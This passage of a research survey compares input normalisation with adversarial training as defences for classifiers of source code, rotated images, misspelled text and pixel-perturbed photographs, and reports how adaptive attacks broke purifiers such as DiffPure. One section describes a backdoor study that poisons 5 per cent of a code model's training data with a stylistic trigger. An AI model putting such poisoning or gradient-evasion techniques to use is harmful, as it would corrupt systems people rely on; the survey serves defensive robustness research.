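| Random forest, normalised | 14.3 | 57.3 | 20.0% | 36.3 | 28.3% |

The normalised LSTM has almost the same threshold in both settings because, although it is much less accurate against 42 changes, the undefended LSTM loses about as much accuracy. Adversarial training has a lower threshold against the stronger attacker because the undefended model's accuracy drops by 20 points, while the adversarially trained model's drops by less than six.

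If attackers alter 5 per cent of the files, the undefended LSTM gets 85.0 per cent of all files right and the normalised one 78.3 per cent. If they alter half, the figures are 54.8 and 75.0 per cent. The thresholds are only estimates, because the accuracy lost on unaltered files varies between rounds. With the same gain under attack, a loss of 5 points would put the LSTM's threshold at 9 per cent, and a loss of 15 points would put it at 23 per cent.

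The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an altered file is $k$ times as costly as one on an ordinary file, the gain under attack counts $k$ times:

$$a^* = \frac{C_0 - C_1}{(C_0 - C_1) + k(A_1 - A_0)}$$

If missing a disguised author is ten times as harmful as wrongly accusing an honest programmer ($k = 10$), normalising the LSTM's input is the better choice once attackers alter about 2 per cent of the files. A malware analyst may well weigh the two errors this way. If the wrong accusation is the greater harm, $k$ is below 1, and attackers must alter a larger share of the files before normalising is the better choice.

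### Preprocessing only helps with the patterns it covers

The drop from 71.2 to 49.9 per cent suggests that a normaliser's list of changes matters more than the model behind it. Newer studies of other code tasks suggest the same. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. After the models were trained, the study applied eight kinds of behaviour-preserving change to programs and measured recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises.

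One of the models, BinShot, converts individual instructions to a standard form before processing them, but this doesn't help if an attacker reorders whole blocks of instructions. When Uhm and colleagues reordered the blocks, BinShot's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.036, while none of the other five models lost more than 0.07. Two of these models, Genius and Gemini, use a map of the possible jumps between blocks, which reordering leaves mostly intact. Rerouting all the jumps through one central switch, however, cut their recall by 0.67 and 0.61. The models also differ in design and training, so these differences may not be due to preprocessing alone.

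A more controlled test comes from the backdoor study mentioned earlier, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, though it concerns a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. The researchers poisoned 5 per cent of the training data of a model that looks for defects in code. Their trigger was an unusual but harmless way of writing one construct. They then imposed different style rules on the code:

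| Style rule | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 89.09% |
| Another way of writing the same construct | 7.15% |
| A rule about a different construct | 88.95% |
| The trigger itself | 99.23% |

The right normalisation rule nearly eliminated the attack, while a rule unrelated to the trigger had no effect. Using the trigger as the normal form made the attack worse because it spread the trigger to code the attacker had never touched. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could accidentally choose it as the normal form when normalising poisoned training data.

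Asking a language model to rewrite code in a standard style needs no fixed list of rules, but it is less reliable. In the same study, ten language models used as normalisers disrupted 78 to 100 per cent of triggers made of inserted code or odd names, but only 48 to 77 per cent of stylistic triggers. Larger models weren't consistently better at this.

Newer classifiers may also need less protection than the LSTM did. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned to recognise authors are substantially more robust to altered code than earlier neural networks. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the same 204-author dataset and the same tree search to test general-purpose language models without fine-tuning. They altered one file in each pair to mislead the model, then asked it whether both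 files had the same author. GPT-4o answered correctly for 65.5 per cent of 200 pairs, and for 70 per cent when the prompt warned of possible tampering. These figures are not directly comparable with the normalised LSTM's 71.2 per cent, because guessing would be right half the time on this question and only once in 204 times on the LSTM's. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.41 with the warning, while the best result on unaltered pairs was 0.78.

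## Rotated images and misspelled text

Source code can change in dozens of ways, and it is hard to write a normaliser that covers them all. Rotating an image is a much simpler change, because a single angle describes it and rotating the image back undoes it. All the rotations of an image therefore form one equivalence group, so in theory normalisation can remove the attacker's advantage completely without lowering the best possible robust accuracy. Misspellings are harder to normalise than rotations, because two different words can turn into the same typo.

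### Using the gradient to choose an angle

In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) rotate every image so that its average brightness gradient points upward. The gradient at a point is the direction in which the image gets brighter fastest. A landscape with a bright sky above dark ground, for example, already has an average gradient that points up. The "orbit" in the method's name is a mathematical term, which here means the set of all rotated versions of an image.

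The normaliser can calculate the right angle directly, without trying out rotations. Let $u(z)$ be the brightness at point $z$, and let $r(\alpha)$ be the matrix that rotates points by the angle $\alpha$. The rotated image is $u_\alpha(z) = u(r(\alpha)z)$, and by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\nabla u_\alpha(z) = r(\alpha)^T\, \nabla u(r(\alpha)z)$$

Now add up the gradients along a circle $Z$ around the centre of the image, and call the total $G(u) = \int_Z \nabla u(z)\,dz$. A rotation maps the circle onto itself, so

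$$G(u_\alpha) = r(\alpha)^T\, G(u)$$

Rotating the image therefore turns the total gradient by the same angle and leaves its length unchanged. If the first coordinate points up, the gradient points up after a rotation by the angle $\hat\alpha$ with

$$\cos\hat\alpha = \frac{G_1}{\|G\|}, \qquad \sin\hat\alpha = \frac{G_2}{\|G\|}$$

For example, $G = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so $\cos\hat\alpha = 0.6$, $\sin\hat\alpha = 0.8$ and $\hat\alpha$ is about 53 degrees. If an attacker has already turned the image by 20 degrees in the same direction, the formula gives 33 degrees, which produces the same final image. The formula needs both the cosine and the sine, because the arccosine alone gives the same angle for a gradient that leans left and one that leans equally far right. An earlier version of the paper, *Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), gave only the arccosine.

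### Photographs, skin lesions and birds

Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000) and photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200). They rotated each test image in steps of one degree. The worst-case column below gives the robust accuracy over these rotations. The last column gives the threshold from the authorship comparison (the share of altered inputs above which the defence is worth using), calculated for the worst case.

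| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Average | Worst case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 | |
| | Orbit mapping | 87.99 | 84.12 | 68.60 | 8.2% |
| | Adversarial training | 69.32 | 68.54 | 50.21 | 33.5% |
| Skin lesions | None | 93.82 | 91.73 | 82.52 | |
| | Orbit mapping | 93.31 | 91.38 | 87.96 | 8.6% |
| | Adversarial training | 92.28 | 91.87 | 85.04 | 37.9% |
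| Birds | None | 77.41 | 52.45 | 8.07 | |
| | Orbit mapping | 71.19 | 71.56 | 58.80 | 10.9% |
| | Adversarial training | 64.54 | 64.07 | 42.82 | 27.0% |

Orbit mapping has higher clean and worst-case accuracy than adversarial training on all three datasets. The gap is small for skin lesions, which have no natural upright position. An ordinary classifier is already trained on lesions at many angles and classifies 82.52 per cent of them correctly at every rotation, so neither defence helps much.

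Cars and birds are usually upright in photographs, so an ordinary classifier can rely on finding wheels or feet at the bottom. Orbit mapping removes this clue. It brings all rotated copies of one car photograph to the same orientation, but it may bring a photograph of another car to a different one, because the angle depends on light and shade rather than on what the picture shows. The classifier then has to recognise cars at many angles. Few photographs change their correct label when rotated, so most of the six points lost on CIFAR-10 probably come from this harder learning task rather than from merging images that need different labels.

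Adversarial training here tried ten random rotations of each image and trained on the worst, which took about five times as much computation as ordinary training. Ten random angles can miss the most damaging one, so a finer search might raise worst-case accuracy, but it would probably not recover the 25 points of clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. Two variants that also penalise differences between predictions for the original and rotated images reached worst-case accuracies of 51.05 and 52.29 per cent, with clean accuracy still below 73 per cent. Training on the original and the worst rotation together kept clean accuracy at 91.15 per cent, but worst-case accuracy fell to 17.15 per cent.

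### Pixels and weak gradients

If the normaliser were exact, orbit mapping would have the same clean, average and worst-case accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the worst case is 19 points below the clean figure. The derivation treats an image as a smooth function, whereas a real image is a grid of pixels. When the image is rotated by 30 degrees, the new grid points fall between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate their values from nearby pixels. The corners also move out of the frame. Rotating the image back doesn't restore it exactly, and its gradient may point in a slightly different direction than before.

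These errors matter most when the total gradient is weak. If $G$ is $(3, 4)$, an error of 0.1 in one component changes the angle by about one degree. If $G$ is $(0.03, 0.04)$, the same error can change the angle by more than 60 degrees. Gandikota and colleagues blurred each image and used two circles to steady the estimate. They measured how much the final orientation of each CIFAR-10 image varied with the starting rotation. The standard deviation was below 4 degrees for over 44 per cent of the images and below 10 degrees for over 78 per cent.

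The interpolation method can change which defence is better. The table shows worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the test images are rotated using three common interpolation methods. Nearest-neighbour copies the closest pixel, bilinear averages the surrounding four, and bicubic uses a larger neighbourhood.

| Defence | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit mapping | 34.57 | 68.60 | 74.49 |
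| Adversarial training (bilinear) | 36.95 | 50.21 | 49.73 |
| Orbit mapping and random rotations in training | 66.22 | 71.09 | 76.44 |

With nearest-neighbour rotation, adversarial training is slightly ahead of orbit mapping alone. Adding random rotations to the training data nearly doubles orbit mapping's accuracy in this case, because the classifier learns to tolerate the normaliser's errors. However, adding orbit mapping only at test time to a classifier trained on random rotations lowered its clean accuracy from 85.54 to 79.26 per cent, possibly because the network had never seen images interpolated twice. The researchers also point out that interpolation errors are more common in artificial tests than in photographs of objects that really are rotated, because a camera turns the scene into pixels only once.

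The same approach has no such gap on point clouds, which describe an object as a list of points in space rather than a grid, so a computer can rotate them without interpolation. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each cloud's directions of greatest spread with the coordinate axes, then classified the result with PointNet, a standard network for such data. Without a defence, PointNet's accuracy was 85.31 per cent on the original clouds and 0.26 per cent in the worst case. With alignment, it was 75.36 per cent on the original clouds, on average and in the worst case. The normaliser is exact here, but it lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, again because the objects had a usual orientation that the network could use.

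### Small changes that flip the normal form

Even an exact normaliser has boundaries where a tiny change to the input produces a very different normal form. Suppose a normaliser rotates each set of points in the plane so that the first point lies to the right of the centre. It leaves the set unchanged if that point starts 0.001 to the right, but turns the whole set by 180 degrees if the point starts 0.001 to the left. Two inputs that differ by only 0.002 in one point can therefore have normal forms that are upside down relative to each other.

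No other rule can avoid this. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous normaliser exists for rotations of two or more points in the plane, or of three or more in space. (Canonicalisation is another word for input normalisation, common in work on rotations and other symmetries.) They also discuss a simpler case that shows why. Suppose we normalise times by dropping the date and keeping only the hours since midnight. Two minutes separate 23:59 from 00:01, but their normal forms are almost 24 hours apart. This happens because the times of day form a closed loop, which has to be cut somewhere to be laid out along a line.

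The guarantee still holds against an attacker who can only rotate the input, since every rotation has the same normal form. But an attacker who can also make small changes that the normaliser doesn't cover can look for an input near a boundary and push it across, so that the classifier receives something very different from the original. An undefended classifier might have been unaffected by such a small change.

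How often inputs come near a boundary depends on the data. *LexiCan* (2026) describes a normaliser for point clouds and tests it by moving the atoms of common molecules in 600 small steps. It counts a jump when the normal form changes by more than a tenth of the molecule's radius in one step. The normaliser made no jumps on four of five paths. On the fifth, which twists hydrogen peroxide through a symmetrical position, it made 24 across 12 rotated copies, compared with 3 for alignment by greatest spread. Symmetrical shapes can cause jumps because several orientations fit the normaliser's rule almost equally well.

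One remedy is to average the classifier's output over several orientations, with weights that change gradually as the input changes. Dym and colleagues prove that this can remove the jumps, but their construction uses up to $n(n-1)$ orientations for $n$ points in space, or up to about a million for a cloud of 1,024 points.

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, let the classifier choose the orientation instead. Their illustration is a person who turns a sheet of paper around to see whether any position makes the picture look like a horse. If $f_j(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $j$, the new score is

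$$F_j(x) = \max_{\alpha} f_j(x \text{ rotated by } \alpha)$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest $F_j$. The best orientation can still jump, but the score can't. If a small change to the input moves the score at every angle by at most 0.01, the maximum also moves by at most 0.01. The method outperformed random rotation in training, ordinary normalisation and networks with built-in symmetry on molecules, proteins and point clouds. Like adversarial training, it involves a search over the feasible set, but it looks for the most convincing version instead of the most damaging one, and it has to repeat the search for every input in use.

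### Learning which way is up

Orbit mapping leaves different cars at different angles, so a normaliser that turned every car upright should lose less accuracy. Researchers have trained networks to do this, but Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, found that such networks become unreliable when the training images have mixed orientations. Their method repeatedly picks out the images with the highest loss, turns them towards the usual position and continues training. On photographs of moths and birds, it did better than earlier learned normalisers and about as well as training the classifier on rotated images. On the moths, accuracy wasn't highest for unrotated images, which suggests the normaliser also turned images that were already upright.

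Large pretrained models make it possible to skip this training. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) generate several versions of an image and keep the one scored as most typical by CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The method also works for changes that are hard to describe with a formula, such as a different camera position. On computer-generated views of objects, accuracy for the hardest viewpoints rose from 12 to 62 per cent. For rotations in steps of 45 degrees, the method had no real advantage over training on rotated images. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, a network reached 72 per cent on rotated images with rotated training data, 72.1 per cent with the normaliser and 73.2 per cent with both. The normaliser also has to generate and score every candidate, typically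 50 to 100 per image when it searches over continuous changes.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar method with retraining more directly. Its normaliser searches for the version of an input that most resembles the classifier's training data. The comparison used handwritten letters and digits from EMNIST and point clouds of objects from ModelNet10. All were randomly rotated, and the characters were also sheared and scaled.

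| Dataset | Retrained on changed inputs: original / changed | Normaliser without retraining: original / changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 98.7 | 95.1 / 89.8 |
| EMNIST | 83.2 / 82.1 | 64.4 / 56.1 |
| ModelNet10 | 80.1 / 83.9 | 60.6 / 59.6 |

Retraining is clearly better on all three, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it can be preferable when the developer knows the changes in advance and can retrain. The normaliser is useful for a classifier that the developer can't modify. The changes are random, so the figures don't show how either approach would do against an attacker who picks the worst one.

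To recover accuracy on ordinary inputs, Lindner and colleagues add a gate that normalises an input only if it looks unusual enough. This restores most of the lost accuracy but creates another boundary at the gate's threshold. An image just below the threshold goes to the classifier unchanged, while a rotated copy just above it is normalised first, so the classifier may receive them in different forms. An attacker could look for rotations that fool the classifier without triggering the gate.

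Distortion in the corrected image can cause more errors than a wrong angle. *SAVLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that corrects for rotation in its camera image before choosing a movement. The controller succeeded at 90.4 per cent of its tasks, compared with 46.0 per cent without the correction. Giving it the true angle raised its success rate only to 90.9 per cent, but replacing the corrected image with a real view from the standard position raised it to 97.3 per cent. Most of the errors that a better normaliser could fix therefore came from distortion, which is similar to the interpolation errors in orbit mapping.

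### Words that share a typo

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applies normalisation to misspelled text. The attacker may edit each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but must leave the first and last letters unchanged. Under these rules, even the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions.

The attacker can turn "at" into "aut" by inserting a letter, and "aunt" into "aut" by deleting one. Since "aut" could come from either word, a normaliser has to give both the same code to protect them completely. "At" and "abet" also share the typo "aet", and "abet" and "about" share "abot". Jones and colleagues draw a graph of the 100,000 most frequent words, with a line joining any two that share a possible typo.

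The safest approach is to give one code to each connected component of this graph, meaning all the words linked by any chain of lines. This resembles the rule in the 2020 preprint by Wang and colleagues and has the same drawback. "At" and "about" share no typos with each other, but they get the same code because each shares a typo with the rare word "abet", so the classifier can't tell these two very common words apart.

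Jones and colleagues therefore also try smaller clusters, which they choose by balancing two objectives. *Stability* measures how few codes the attacker can produce from each word. If $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, and $B(w)$ is the set of codes that $w$ and its typos can receive, then

$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|$$

*Fidelity* measures how well the codes keep words apart. Each word has a vector $v_w$ with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, and each cluster has the frequency-weighted average $\mu$ of its words' vectors:

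$$\mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\|v_w - \mu_{\mathrm{cluster}(w)}\|^2$$

Merging two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$ lowers fidelity by $2pq/(p+q)$, which is small if either word is rare. The overall score is $\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that raises the score most, until no merger raises it. A typo that several words share gets the code of the most frequent of those words.

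Suppose a text consists only of "at" (50 per cent of words), "about" (40 per cent) and "abet" (10 per cent). With $\gamma = 0.3$, the value used in the experiments, three possible clusterings score as follows:

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| at / about / abet | −1.20 | 0 | −0.840 |
| at / about, abet | −1.10 | −0.16 | −0.818 |
| at, about, abet | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.874 |

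The middle option is best. It keeps the two common words apart, and only "abet" has typos with two different codes.

### Robust accuracy on six language tasks

Jones and colleagues trained BERT, then a widely used language model, on the coded text. They tested it on six tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. Because each sentence has few possible codes, they could nearly always check all of them and calculate the true robust accuracy. For the other defences, they could only measure accuracy against a limited attack. All figures are averages over the six tasks.

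| Defence | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | |
| Random typos in training | 83.1% | 12.2% | |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
| Codes for connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes for smaller clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The typo corrector, by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), is a neural network that predicts the intended word. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, and an attacker can search for typos that cause errors. A perfect corrector would be better than the codes, because it would protect every word without merging any.

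The study has no full adversarial-training baseline, so it doesn't show that normalisation is better than adversarial training for text. BERT splits words into pieces, and a typo can change the number of pieces, which rules out the usual gradient search. Jones and colleagues also left out adversarial training with searches that don't use gradients, because earlier work had found it little better than training on random typos. The 12.2 per cent in the table is for random typos, which are usually less damaging than those an attacker would choose.

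The researchers also varied $\gamma$ on the film reviews, and robust accuracy rose and then fell as the clusters shrank. With very large clusters, the attacker can change almost nothing, but the classifier loses so much information that it makes many mistakes on correctly spelled text. Splitting the largest clusters separates common words such as "at" and "about", which raises standard accuracy and gives the attacker few new options. Further splits separate words that do share typos, and the attacker's options multiply across a sentence. Eventually the attacker gains more from each split than the classifier does. The best balance differs between tasks. For matching questions, connected components had slightly higher robust accuracy than smaller clusters, 82.2 against 81.4 per cent.

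The problem is much easier when the groups don't overlap. If the attacker may only rearrange the letters inside a word, sorting those letters gives an exact normal form, and each scrambled word belongs to exactly one group. Some distinct words, such as "form" and "from", then share a code. Standard and robust accuracy were both 81.4 per cent, less than five points below BERT's standard accuracy without a defence.

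### Typos outside the list

The guarantee for single edits depends heavily on how the attacker is restricted. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked a BERT model defended by the smaller-cluster codes on film reviews. Under restrictions like those above, the attack succeeded 0.96 per cent of the time. Lifting only the restriction to lowercase English letters raised the success rate to 98.09 per cent. The rate was 88.93 per cent when the attack could change a word's first letter, and 71.72 per cent when it could change the last. With no such restrictions, every attack succeeded against both the codes and the typo corrector.

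They also carried out the adversarial training that the 2020 study lacked, using an efficient search that changes one character at a time without gradients. Training against single edits reduced the attack's success rate from 64.02 to 20.34 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 92.43 to 87.20 per cent. The model with codes had a clean accuracy of only 83.94 per cent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is the more promising defence against character changes. The evidence is suggestive, but the attacks weren't equally strong, since the adversarially trained model faced one edit per sentence and the model with codes faced up to ten. A defender could also add capital letters, spaces and first letters to the normaliser's list, although this would merge more words.

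Larger language models cope better with misspellings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models kept more of their accuracy as the number of typos rose from one to sixteen, though all lost some. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes earlier work on translation in which GPT-4 came close to human resilience. The advantage of size may not extend to every language. Korean groups letters into syllable blocks, and a typo can change a letter inside a block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of four language models fell steadily as such typos increased, and that having more parameters didn't solve the problem.

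The Korean study also gives a reason not to correct all text automatically. Grammar-correction tools aren't designed for typos inside a syllable and may change what a sentence means. The study's method instead uses a signal in the model's internal activity to detect typos, and applies special reasoning instructions when it detects one. Like the gate for rotated images, this leaves most ordinary inputs alone, but it protects the model only when the typo is detected.

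## Small pixel changes and language-model prompts, where no exact normal form exists

The words "at" and "about" got the same code because a chain of shared typos connects them. Small pixel changes also link images into chains, and these reach much further. No preprocessor can give each photograph and all its altered copies a normal form that no other photograph shares, so for images a defender can only approximate one. Researchers call this purification when it is meant to remove an attacker's changes.

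### Why closeness does not chain

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel that starts at 100 can become 108, and one that starts at 108 can become 116, but one that starts at 100 cannot become 116. These changes therefore don't divide images into equivalence groups, because all members of such a group must be interchangeable.

A normaliser $N$ that protects every possible image has to satisfy

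$$\max_i |z_i - x_i| \le 8 \implies N(z) = N(x)$$

Suppose two images must share a normal form whenever no pixel differs by more than 8 levels. Then an image with a pixel at 100 must have the same form as a copy with that pixel at 108, which must have the same form as a copy with it at 116, and so on. All the pixels can change at once, so any image can be turned into any other in at most 32 such steps, enough to take a pixel from 0 to 255. A normaliser that meets the condition must therefore give every image the same form.

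Protecting only real photographs doesn't solve the problem. If a camera pans slowly enough from a dog to a cat, each frame differs from the one before by less than 8 levels (ignoring sensor noise), so a normaliser that protected every frame would give the dog and the cat the same normal form. For a fixed collection of images that lie far apart, the defender could map each altered image back to the nearest original, but a new photograph has no stored original to map back to.

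A useful preprocessor therefore has borders between its normal forms, and an attacker can push an image that lies near a border across it. This is harmless if the classifier gives both forms the same label, but then the protection depends on how well the classifier has learned.

### Rounding and compression

Rounding each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 turns everything from 80 to 111 into 96, and everything from 112 to 143 into 128. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8, a pixel that starts at 100 stays between 92 and 108, and rounding removes the change completely. If the pixel starts at 108, the attacker can raise it to 112, and rounding turns that change of 4 into a change of 32. Half of the values in each band are close enough to an edge for the attacker to move them into the next band, which is about 1,500 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image if they are evenly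 spread. Wider bands leave fewer values near an edge but remove more detail from the image.

Rounding pixel values can still stop an attacker who doesn't expect it. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted adversarial examples for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to the ordinary image format, which stores whole numbers, and about 38 per cent of them stopped working (*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*). An attacker who knows about the conversion can round the values during the search and keep only the examples that still work.

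JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include the attacker's changes. It adds very little time per query, but its artefacts can make ordinary images differ from the classifier's training images and so reduce clean accuracy. *Shield* (2018) describes an early defence of this kind and recommends combining it with other defences.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared JPEG with learned codecs, which are neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. Two of the codecs have a realism setting. At high realism, they fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the original. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled correctly under attacks adapted to the codec.

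| Codec | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30 | 8.60 | 4.10 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50 | 21.18 | 7.98 |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions are genuinely harder to attack. That may be right, but their attacks normally ran for only ten search steps, and the team tried fewer kinds of attack on MRIC than on the other codecs. A longer search might lower the best figures.

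### Why early tests overstated robustness

Projected gradient descent searches for adversarial examples by calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. If the system rounds its input, most small changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction. Adversarial examples may still exist, but this search won't find them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide gradients. The defence may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may be random, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

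For the first problem, they ran the preprocessor normally but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This often works because a preprocessor has to return something close to its input if the classifier is to recognise it. For random defences, they averaged over many draws $t$ of the random transformation, using the fact that

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

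Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for a method that encodes pixel values in discrete steps, for a set of image transformations, and for random resizing and padding. A purifier based on an image generator kept 9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it hid gradients.

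They also list warning signs of a faulty attack. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and attacks should succeed more often when the limit on pixel changes is higher. With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails on some images is faulty.

### Random transformations

A random preprocessor might resize, shift or blur each image by a different amount every time. This disrupts changes that only work at exact pixel positions, and applying one transformation takes almost no time. However, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most such defences have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary projected gradient descent. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is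 a principled reason for it.

This is difficult partly because the classifier has to cope with the randomness too. Clean accuracy suffers unless the classifier recognises a photograph however the preprocessor resizes it, but if it does, resizing hardly affects its predictions and probably doesn't hinder the attacker much either.

Randomness also makes robustness harder to define. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier in 20 per cent of random draws. A test with one draw will usually count the image as safe. But an attacker who submits it ten times has about an 89 per cent chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of succeeding at least once. If the system instead takes a majority vote over many draws, the attack almost always fails.

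*Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging a random defence by its average prediction over enough draws to make that average stable. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) warns that testing a single draw understates the risk from attackers who resubmit an input. This matters less for a login page that can block somebody after ten attempts than for a spam filter that may let the sender try as often as they like.

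### Adding noise and then removing it

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. A diffusion purifier first adds noise to the input and then has the model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. For an image $x$, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, dates from 2022. With a common noise schedule and 100 of 1,000 steps, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 41 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, about five times the attacker's limit of 8.

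The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without erasing the picture. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that clean accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps rose from 30 to 300. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), a moderate amount of noise gives the best robust accuracy. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, try to ease this trade-off by adding strong noise only to the parts of the image that the classifier relies on most.

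Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves an altered image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the straight-line distance from the original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The diffusion model removes the noise by generating new detail, and the result depends heavily on the random numbers it draws. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original.

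When Liu and Wei held the random numbers fixed, the purifier behaved more like a normaliser. It shrank a cloud of slightly altered copies of one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, while an exact normaliser would shrink it to zero. When the random numbers varied, the radius grew to 3.28. An attacker therefore has to overcome both the partial merging of nearby images and a large amount of randomness, but Liu and Wei count only the merging as genuine robustness.

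DiffPure lowers clean accuracy by a few percentage points. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured 89.00 per cent on CIFAR-10 with one purification per image and 93.33 per cent when they averaged the predictions from 50 purifications. Athalye and colleagues' undefended network, of a similar type, reached 95 per cent.

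The standard test may miss part of the accuracy loss. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, found that diffusion purifiers cause extra errors on images with shifted colours. Classifiers usually learn from images with artificially varied colours, but diffusion models don't, so a purifier tends to make an unusual image look more like the ones it learned from. They tested only attackers who didn't know about the purifier, but these errors occur even without an attack.

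### How far DiffPure's measured robustness fell

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. Calculating an exact gradient meant storing every denoising step, which took too much memory, so the attack used an approximation called the adjoint method. Lee and Kim measured 74.38 per cent accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method, and 46.84 per cent when it imitated the purifier with fewer steps and calculated the gradient through those directly.

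Later studies obtained exact gradients by recomputing each step when needed instead of storing it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also found mistakes in earlier code that did this. In some cases, rounding made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier.

| Test of DiffPure | How it counts a prediction | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | One purification | 70.64% |
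| Lee and Kim | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Average of 50 purifications | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Wrong if any of 10 fails | 17.19% |

Gaps of a few points between rows mean little, because the classifiers differ somewhat and Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images, which gives a margin of error of about six points. Better attacks cause the drop from about 70 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, and letting the attacker try again causes the further drop to 17 per cent.

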